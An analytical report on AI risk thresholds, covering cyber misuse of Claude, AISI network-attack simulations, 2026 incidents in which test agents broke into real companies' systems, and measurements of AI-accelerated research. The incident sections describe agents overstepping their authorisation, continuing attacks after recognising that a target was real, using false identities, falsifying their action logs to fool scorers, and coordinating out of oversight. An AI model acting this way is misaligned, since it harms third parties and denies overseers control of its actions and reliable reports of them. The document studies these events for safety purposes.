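*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so it gives a broader picture of how attackers use models than a few dramatic cases can. The researchers matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

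Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About two-thirds (560) got help writing malware, but only 6.5% (54) used the model to move from machine to machine inside a network. The catalogue's "impact" category, which covers disrupting or destroying systems and data, accounted for 2.8% of the actions the researchers recorded.

The rise in risk is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and they concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Their score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage, so someone who builds working malware can score highly with no known victims. The score helps a company decide which accounts to investigate first, but it does not measure how many attacks succeed. The researchers also write that the number of attackers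 using AI is growing, but a percentage within a selected sample cannot establish that.

Their most relevant result for the thresholds is that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of the score. That fits the theory that a model can substitute for technical skill. But the same company assigned both ratings, so another team should check them.

### The operations Anthropic disrupted in 2026

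Anthropic described larger thefts in its September 2026 report. The table sets out four of the cyber cases.

| Who Anthropic thinks did it | Reach | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority; mail from at least eight organisations; software for a drone's vision system |
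| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Students' personal data from an education company; names, telephone numbers and addresses held by a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Several companies and, through one software supplier, about 200 of its customers | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
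| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | Party donors' and members' records; about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Anthropic firmly attributes only the Russian operation to a state. The Chinese-speaking group collected public material that matched a state's intelligence priorities, but it carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, which does not obviously fit an assignment from Chinese intelligence.

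The criminal cases show most clearly how quickly these thefts can happen. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic's investigators estimate that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but they had no comparison group of attackers without AI.

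The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarised the findings as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. It also treats an attack's autonomy and severity as separate, because a person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. OpenAI's High threshold depends heavily on automation, so a model below it could contribute to serious harm, and a model that reaches it might contribute to none.

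### What outsiders can confirm

All these accounts come from Anthropic, but readers can check more of the September report than of the one on GTG-1002. For several operations, the September report lists malware, internet addresses or other traces that defenders can look for in their own records. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on a method the Russian group used against hotel guests, which supports the claim that the attacks took place. It helps less in judging Claude's role, because only Anthropic can see what the attackers asked Claude to do. Verizon included some of the banned-account results in its annual report on data breaches, but it did so as Anthropic's partner, not as an independent checker.

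*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It grades the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases, but a statement from the model's developer, backed by evidence such as usage records, can be enough for that grade. Readers depend on a single publisher for 201 of the 289 attacks, while 57 have two or more independent publishers.

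The tracker's count rose from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The number of attacks in which AI reportedly carried out attack work, rather than only assisting a person, rose from 13 to 79. Some of this increase may come from investigators and journalists looking harder. The tracker also includes frauds that used faked voices and video, which have little to do with the cyber thresholds. Still, the record comes from many companies and agencies, so it is hard to dismiss as one developer's publicity.

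### The damage so far

No published case approaches OpenAI's standard of severity. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the thief would have collected $8.5 million. Repairs and lawsuits can cost far more than a ransom, but even a hundred times that sum would be $850 million, less than 1% of the $200 billion that is about the least "hundreds of billions" can mean. Anthropic reports no deaths in any of these cases. The nearest thing to a physical threat was criminals' unverified claim that they could control the current in electric-car chargers at people's homes.

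Many smaller attacks could add up to a severe loss, which is what OpenAI fears from automation. If the average attack costs its victims $10 million, it would take 20,000 attacks to do $200 billion of damage. The tracker lists 177 for most of 2026. It must miss many attacks, but it would have to miss over 99% of them for the total to be that high.

These comparisons work better for extortion than for espionage, because extortion victims can add up their losses. The Russian group stole information about military drones during a war, and if that information helps an army kill people, nobody may ever connect the deaths to a model. The absence of known severe harm is therefore stronger evidence about crime than about espionage.

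### The British government's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

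AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The results on "Cooling Tower" are therefore better evidence that the later version had improved than the rise from three successes to six is.

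Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its attempts, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 60%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of successful attacks.

The same arithmetic shows why defenders matter. AISI's simulations had no active defenders, gave the model access to the network from the start, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, about 19% of attempts (0.95³²) would get past them, and a model that finished 60% of undefended attempts would finish about 12%. Each company would be much safer, but an attacker who tried ten such companies would still have about a 71% chance of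 taking over at least one.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but that it is uncertain how the model would perform against a well-defended one. OpenAI's definition of High refers to reasonably hardened targets, so this finding does not establish that Mythos could meet it.

AISI has also measured the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are very uncertain because only six tasks were at least eight hours long, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But in this case AISI's earlier estimates had understated the pace of progress, whereas accelerationists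 expect exaggeration.

### OpenAI's High and Critical decisions

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber operations as a precaution. Criminals and spies had already used Claude to cause observable harm, which is evidence against the objection that cyber thresholds respond only to imaginary dangers. But a threshold designed for severe harm may do little to prevent the lesser harms that come first, because a company's models can stay below it while people use them to steal.

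Then, in September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. The grounds were stronger than for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had confirmed this rating but not the earlier one. It based the rating on what the model could do and did not claim that anyone had misused it.

OpenAI then limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Such limits suit this domain better than a ban on the subject, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. For example, the Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber would also have been valuable to a criminal. Anthropic takes a similar approach. Guru and colleagues report that it blocks some requests outright, such as those for ransomware, and sends riskier work that could serve either side through a programme that verifies defenders.

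The limits also hinder defenders, and neither company has measured how much. A small hospital's only technician may need the same help as a large security firm but have less time to apply for it, and attackers could strike before the application is approved.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but held it back from general release while it used a programme called Project Glasswing to study the model's ability to attack computer systems. That month David Sacks said that Anthropic had a pattern of using fear to sell its products. No test of the model can settle a claim about the company's motives, but outsiders could check whether the fear had any basis.

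AISI's results suggest that it did. The institute had tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and had its own simulations, so it could assess Mythos Preview without relying on Anthropic's claims. The model also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in breaking into test systems. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The AI Action Plan that Sacks signed had also warned of cyberattacks.

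GPT-5.5's results partly support each side. GPT-5.5, a rival's model, matched the first version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its own product. But if other companies can reach the same level so soon, one company's restriction gives defenders little extra time unless its rivals restrict their models too.

AISI adds that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Some sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, had also become more concerned by May 2026. The security researchers who criticised the GTG-1002 report were asking for better evidence about one campaign, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so their complaints do not count against AISI's tests.

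As of its September report, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. An accelerationist could take this as proof that the warning was overblown, while Anthropic could credit its safeguards. One case in the report gives Anthropic's reading some support. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of accessing an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. However, Anthropic did not name the model, and nobody knows how much more damage he could have done with it.

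The attackers used models that were already on sale, sometimes with access stolen from paying customers. That is a reason to put at least as much effort into catching misuse of ordinary models as into restricting the best ones. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would give a better idea of how much more dangerous the best models are.

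## Autonomy thresholds and the record of agents exceeding their instructions

The accelerationist critique is strongest against the autonomy thresholds. The cyber thresholds started from a known danger, since criminals stole data long before AI. But researchers based the first autonomy threshold, proposed in 2023, on a thought experiment about a machine that spreads by itself. At the time, no AI system had ever done this, so nobody could say how often it happens, and developers had no agreed test for it.

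Events in the summer of 2026 answered part of this critique. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the systems of companies nobody had told them to attack. People have cited these events as proof of three claims that each need their own evidence: that agents exceed their instructions, that they can keep themselves running without human help, and that they pursue goals against their makers.

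### Autonomous replication, the first threshold

The first threshold came from ARC Evals, the team that became METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called it "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a system can make money, spend it on more computing power, install its own weights on new machines, and try another approach when one fails.

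They chose this ability because it would make every other risk harder to estimate. If a model could spread copies outside human control, a developer would have to consider what thousands or millions of those copies might do over several years. The definition does not require the model to escape from its developer on its own, since a thief could steal the weights.

The team also built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on 12 tasks, all of which it thought easier than replication. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file to tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the student task, one agent researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of replication, but that the tests could not rule it out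 for the next generation of models.

These researchers had expected a danger, looked for it and reported that it was not there. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they were only speculating. But they tested only whether models could replicate. When a model refused a task, a person rewrote the refusal and let the agent continue, so even a success would not have shown that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

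Developers have since moved away from this threshold. Anthropic's autonomy threshold now concerns sabotage, and in April 2025 OpenAI downgraded autonomous replication to a research topic because it considered the threat models immature.

OpenAI's decision could be a sign of learning, since it applied a standard that critics had been asking for. But OpenAI cited no test in which models had done worse than expected, and models were getting better at replication tasks. It also kept its threshold for AI self-improvement, although its account of how that would cause harm was hardly more developed. OpenAI seems to have applied its criteria unevenly, though the list was not arbitrary.

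### What the replication tests measure

AISI also tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's caution that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

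AISI tests the component tasks of replication separately, in a sealed environment, and where possible uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers. A 60% success rate on these tasks does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. A model could score 60% by always completing six of ten necessary tasks and always failing the other four, in which case it could never replicate.

A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but AISI acknowledges that a model that passed them all might still fail in the real world. The tests therefore become less useful as scores rise, as virology exams do. The critics' complaint that there is no test is out of date, but no test yet shows that a model has crossed this threshold. The published results cover models only up to 2025.

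### What happened in 2026

Three organisations disclosed that models had acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI also let outsiders examine its agents' records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. In all three cases, the testers had left off safeguards that normally protect the public, to measure what the models could do.

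| Who ran the tests | What the agents did | Who was affected | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated shared an improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face; a customer of Modal, a cloud company; OpenAI itself | Passwords, keys and limited private data from Hugging Face; control of one of OpenAI's research clusters |
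| Anthropic, from April | In 6 of 141,006 runs, models entered real systems while looking for a test target | Three organisations | Passwords and keys; access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data; 15 systems ran a model's malicious software |
| AISI, late July | In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into public software by using false identities | Software maintainers and other people online | AISI found no real-world harm; a human reviewer refused the code |

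The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed did actual harm, but far less than the catastrophes that thresholds describe. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

These disclosures also give the first rough base rates, which differ widely. Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500, and AISI's is about one in 12. Claude Mythos 5 apparently accounted for nine of AISI's ten cases, in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one case in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

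Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted break-ins across a large and varied set of tests, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of one hard challenge that gave agents open internet access. Neither figure measures how often agents do such things for ordinary customers, and AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

OpenAI's case also shows that a rate for single agents can mislead, because an agent that would rarely attack anyone when working alone may do so readily once others have started. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack.

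### The case that people and engineering failed

Much of the record supports critics who see these incidents as failures of engineering and oversight. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software through which a model acts). It found no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

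AISI also accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given its agents open internet access without telling them what they were forbidden to do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete legitimately.

Many of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. They came from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software through a specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but wrote that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up a check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

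People at OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios also reports that agents got into a user's account at another, unnamed service. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely.

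A publicity stunt is unlikely, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one, meant to show off powerful products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's agents, and AISI has no models to sell.

### The case that the threat model was right

People who take autonomy thresholds seriously reply that their threat model requires only that a capable system pursue a goal by means nobody approved, whether or not it is malicious. AISI's account fits this description. Its agent deceived while trying to complete its task, although nobody had told it to. The institute wrote that such behaviour had until recently been "largely theoretical".

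Poor oversight gave the agents the opportunity, but it does not fully explain why they took it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. In four of Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and it continued the attack every time. OpenAI's agents were often explicit about this too. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra".

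OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and treats it as more than a security lapse. It found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then rewarded them.

Not every accident with an agent should count as a success for the threat model. Its prediction is testable only if some result would count against it, such as agents noticing that they have left their task and stopping. A few agents did stop or refuse. Anthropic's newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real, though it had already broken in. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But most carried on. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did so.

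The prediction was therefore right about unsanctioned action but less accurate about how it would happen. In 2023 the researchers worried that a system would copy itself, but OpenAI had launched all of these agents itself, and the danger came from separate agents finding one another and pooling their work.

The evidence supports both readings. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented most of the damage, and developers need these safeguards because models will sometimes act this way. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the incidents did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's report added evidence from an independent tester, though the models that misbehaved came from the same two companies.

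### Exceeding instructions, surviving unaided and opposing one's makers

The record is good evidence that agents exceed their instructions, at least in permissive tests. OpenAI's case is the clearest because the instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and the agents discussed that rule at length while trying to get around it. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because the prompt did not limit where the model could look.

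There is much less evidence that agents can sustain themselves. The table compares the four abilities in the 2023 definition with the closest events of 2026.

| Ability | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Make money | Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting funds to pay for a telephone number, and failed |
| Get more computing power | OpenAI's agents ran programs on other companies' machines until Hugging Face had them shut out |
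| Install its own weights on new machines | Anthropic found that no model had copied itself out; OpenAI's summary of its incident mentions no such attempt |
| Change approach after a failure | Agents did this repeatedly in all three sets of tests |

The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and the attack faded. But an agent's work could continue after it stopped. One agent with little of its computing budget left passed its notes to another that had far more. When OpenAI's repairs wiped an early message board, agents built a new one within days. The 2023 definition did not cover this kind of persistence, but it ends when the developer switches off the agents and clears the shared storage.

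These results make OpenAI's decision to drop the replication threshold look reasonable with respect to replication. But the company did not replace it with another autonomy threshold, so its framework had none for agents that break out of a test and work together.

It is harder to judge whether agents pursue goals against their makers. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, although their behavior resembles an attempt to deceive OpenAI.

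Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, a goal nobody had assigned. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, the agents helped the group out of misplaced habit rather than as part of a plan against the company.

The most troubling events for OpenAI came after July 13. Agents turned to attacking its internal networks and had full control of a research cluster by July 19. METR investigated only the period up to July 13, so outsiders have not reported on the agents' reasoning during that attack.

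METR's other findings need some caution too. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and agreed on the questions with them beforehand. They could not run the main model, and the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

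Anthropic's autonomy threshold requires only that sabotage be plausible, not proof of hostile goals. An agent that falsifies its records to pass a test could corrupt the evidence about a model's safety without wanting to harm its developer. The tampering at OpenAI is therefore the best evidence so far for this threshold, although nobody has observed a catastrophe that began this way.

A fuller investigation could test the two readings against each other. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that investigators trace such behaviour to particular training runs, check whether the developer's remedies would work, and ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The August investigation covered none of this. The engineering explanation would be largely sufficient if agents stopped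 breaking out once they had solvable tasks and clear limits. Otherwise, developers would have to look for the cause in how they train the models.

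## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

A model can reach the AI research threshold while doing exactly what its developer wants. The worry is that models will improve too quickly for anyone to learn what each one can do or to build protections against it.

The threat model has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner from one to the next.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Models do a large share of the work of improving AI | Measured, mostly by the developers and partly with their own models as judges |
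| AI improves faster as a result | Measured at Anthropic, with a wide margin of error |
| Each better model speeds up the work again, so the acceleration sustains itself | Estimated by economists from rough figures |
| Safeguards and human oversight fall behind, and a dangerous ability arrives before anyone is ready | Assumed |

Anthropic's project to find ways around its own chemical and biological filters, which took seven and a half months, illustrates the fourth step. If AI progress doubled in speed, models would advance as much during a project of that length as they previously did in 15 months. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But AI could also help people build safeguards faster, and if it sped up model development and safeguard work equally,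 the safeguards would not fall behind.

Anthropic's policy covers automated research in any field, such as energy, robotics or weapons, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, the company tests only whether its models can automate AI research, which probably suits them best and is easier to assess. It also thinks that faster AI research could very quickly bring about all the other dangers in its policy.

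### How developers word the threshold

Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it several times. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, and the July 2026 version sets the baseline for that doubling. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

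The July revision excluded the case where AI makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slows down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process. That is a sensible reason, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach as the company's models were getting closer to it. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

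OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model High if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rated a model Critical if the model surpassed human research scientists, or if it led to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. A company whose progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set one level for AI that has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost.

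All three companies also have to distinguish how much work AI does from how fast research moves. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the whole project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. The unchanged half might be waiting for experiments to run, or deciding which ones are worth running.

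### The objection that the basis is missing

An accelerationist can object that nobody has ever seen a technology improve itself in this way, so there is no past case from which to estimate the danger. The closest cases count against the threat model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort because good ideas became harder to find. But the products of these industries could not do the research themselves, so this evidence can't establish what AI will do.

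The harm is also indirect. Unlike the theft of a database, a doubled rate of progress hurts nobody by itself, and it could bring new medicines sooner. Someone who agrees with Andreessen that slowing AI leads to deaths would welcome crossing this threshold. A developer who calls it a danger must also assume that safeguards will fall behind.

The critics' third complaint is that developers produce most of the measurements themselves. The table lists the main ones.

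| What the developer measured | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More lines of code need not mean better research |
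| Choices in AI research, Claude against human researchers | Claude did better 50% of the time with 2025 models and 64% with Mythos Preview | Choosing well is only part of research |
| How much more productive Anthropic's staff feel with AI | About 4 times with Mythos Preview | Staff estimated it themselves |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | It measures what OpenAI spends, not what it gets |

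These figures are consistent with each other and have risen fast, but none of them measures the rate of progress. The example of the 100-day project shows how much such a figure can differ from that rate. The 26% figure also describes work that people still supervised. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included it in a list of complaints about Anthropic, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, so the company's critics on the safety side take the number seriously too.

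### What outsiders have found about AI doing research

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside measure. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A research project can take months, so the measure becomes unreliable long before it could show that a model can run one.

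Long coding tasks may also be the wrong thing to measure. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical reply to *AI 2027*, points out that the scenario assumes very strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

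This evidence covers only two projects, and better models have come out since. But it is the kind of evidence the critics ask for, because people who knew the subject judged the finished research. It suggests that research judgement was the part of the work that AI had not sped up by mid-2026.

The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar view of OpenAI's data in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read the models' results on real research tasks from inside the company as flat. That is evidence against the first step of the threat model at OpenAI, though scores on hard tasks can also stay flat just before they rise. On September 28, 22 researchers published a paper with an outlook of much faster progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects that take several months by mid-2028. These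 extrapolations depend on task-length trends continuing well past the point where METR can measure them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is improving faster because of AI, the second step of the threat model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied the company's data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI.

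METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

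Anthropic's threshold of 2 is inside that interval, so the scores alone cannot show whether the company has crossed it. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. The acceleration is more likely to be real under the second explanation than under the first.

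METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. People still direct the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the gain came from staff using models as assistants.

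Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate and the figure of 1.9 could both be right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The staff may also have overestimated their gains, since METR relied on interviews and informal polls on Slack.

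Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) notes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased Anthropic models. Developers say that some harms come to light late, and in this case the relevant evidence was inside the company.

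People who worry about AI had not predicted a doubling, either, which suggests they were not exaggerating to frighten the public. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%.

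The report's main weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's 80% largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason if the threat model is right, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

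### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The threat model's third step requires acceleration to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues use this term for cases where better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress, even if a company adds no people or computing power. A company could instead double its pace once, perhaps by automating nearly all of its programming, and then continue at the new speed, which would not meet this definition.

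They work out when this would happen by following the loop from one model to the next. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better methods) > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. The economists estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They put the third term at about 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch's index rise with computing. The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

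The economists estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A 15% gain per point would have required staff to be more than nine times as productive. The economists concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

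The result is cautious even though the lead author works at METR, which also helped pay for the research. It is also very rough, because the calculation combines a survey about one model with the test score of another. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below 15%. They also suspect research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If it had grown sixfold with no extra gain in efficiency, the return to research would fall to about 0.6 and the required gain would rise to about 25% per point.

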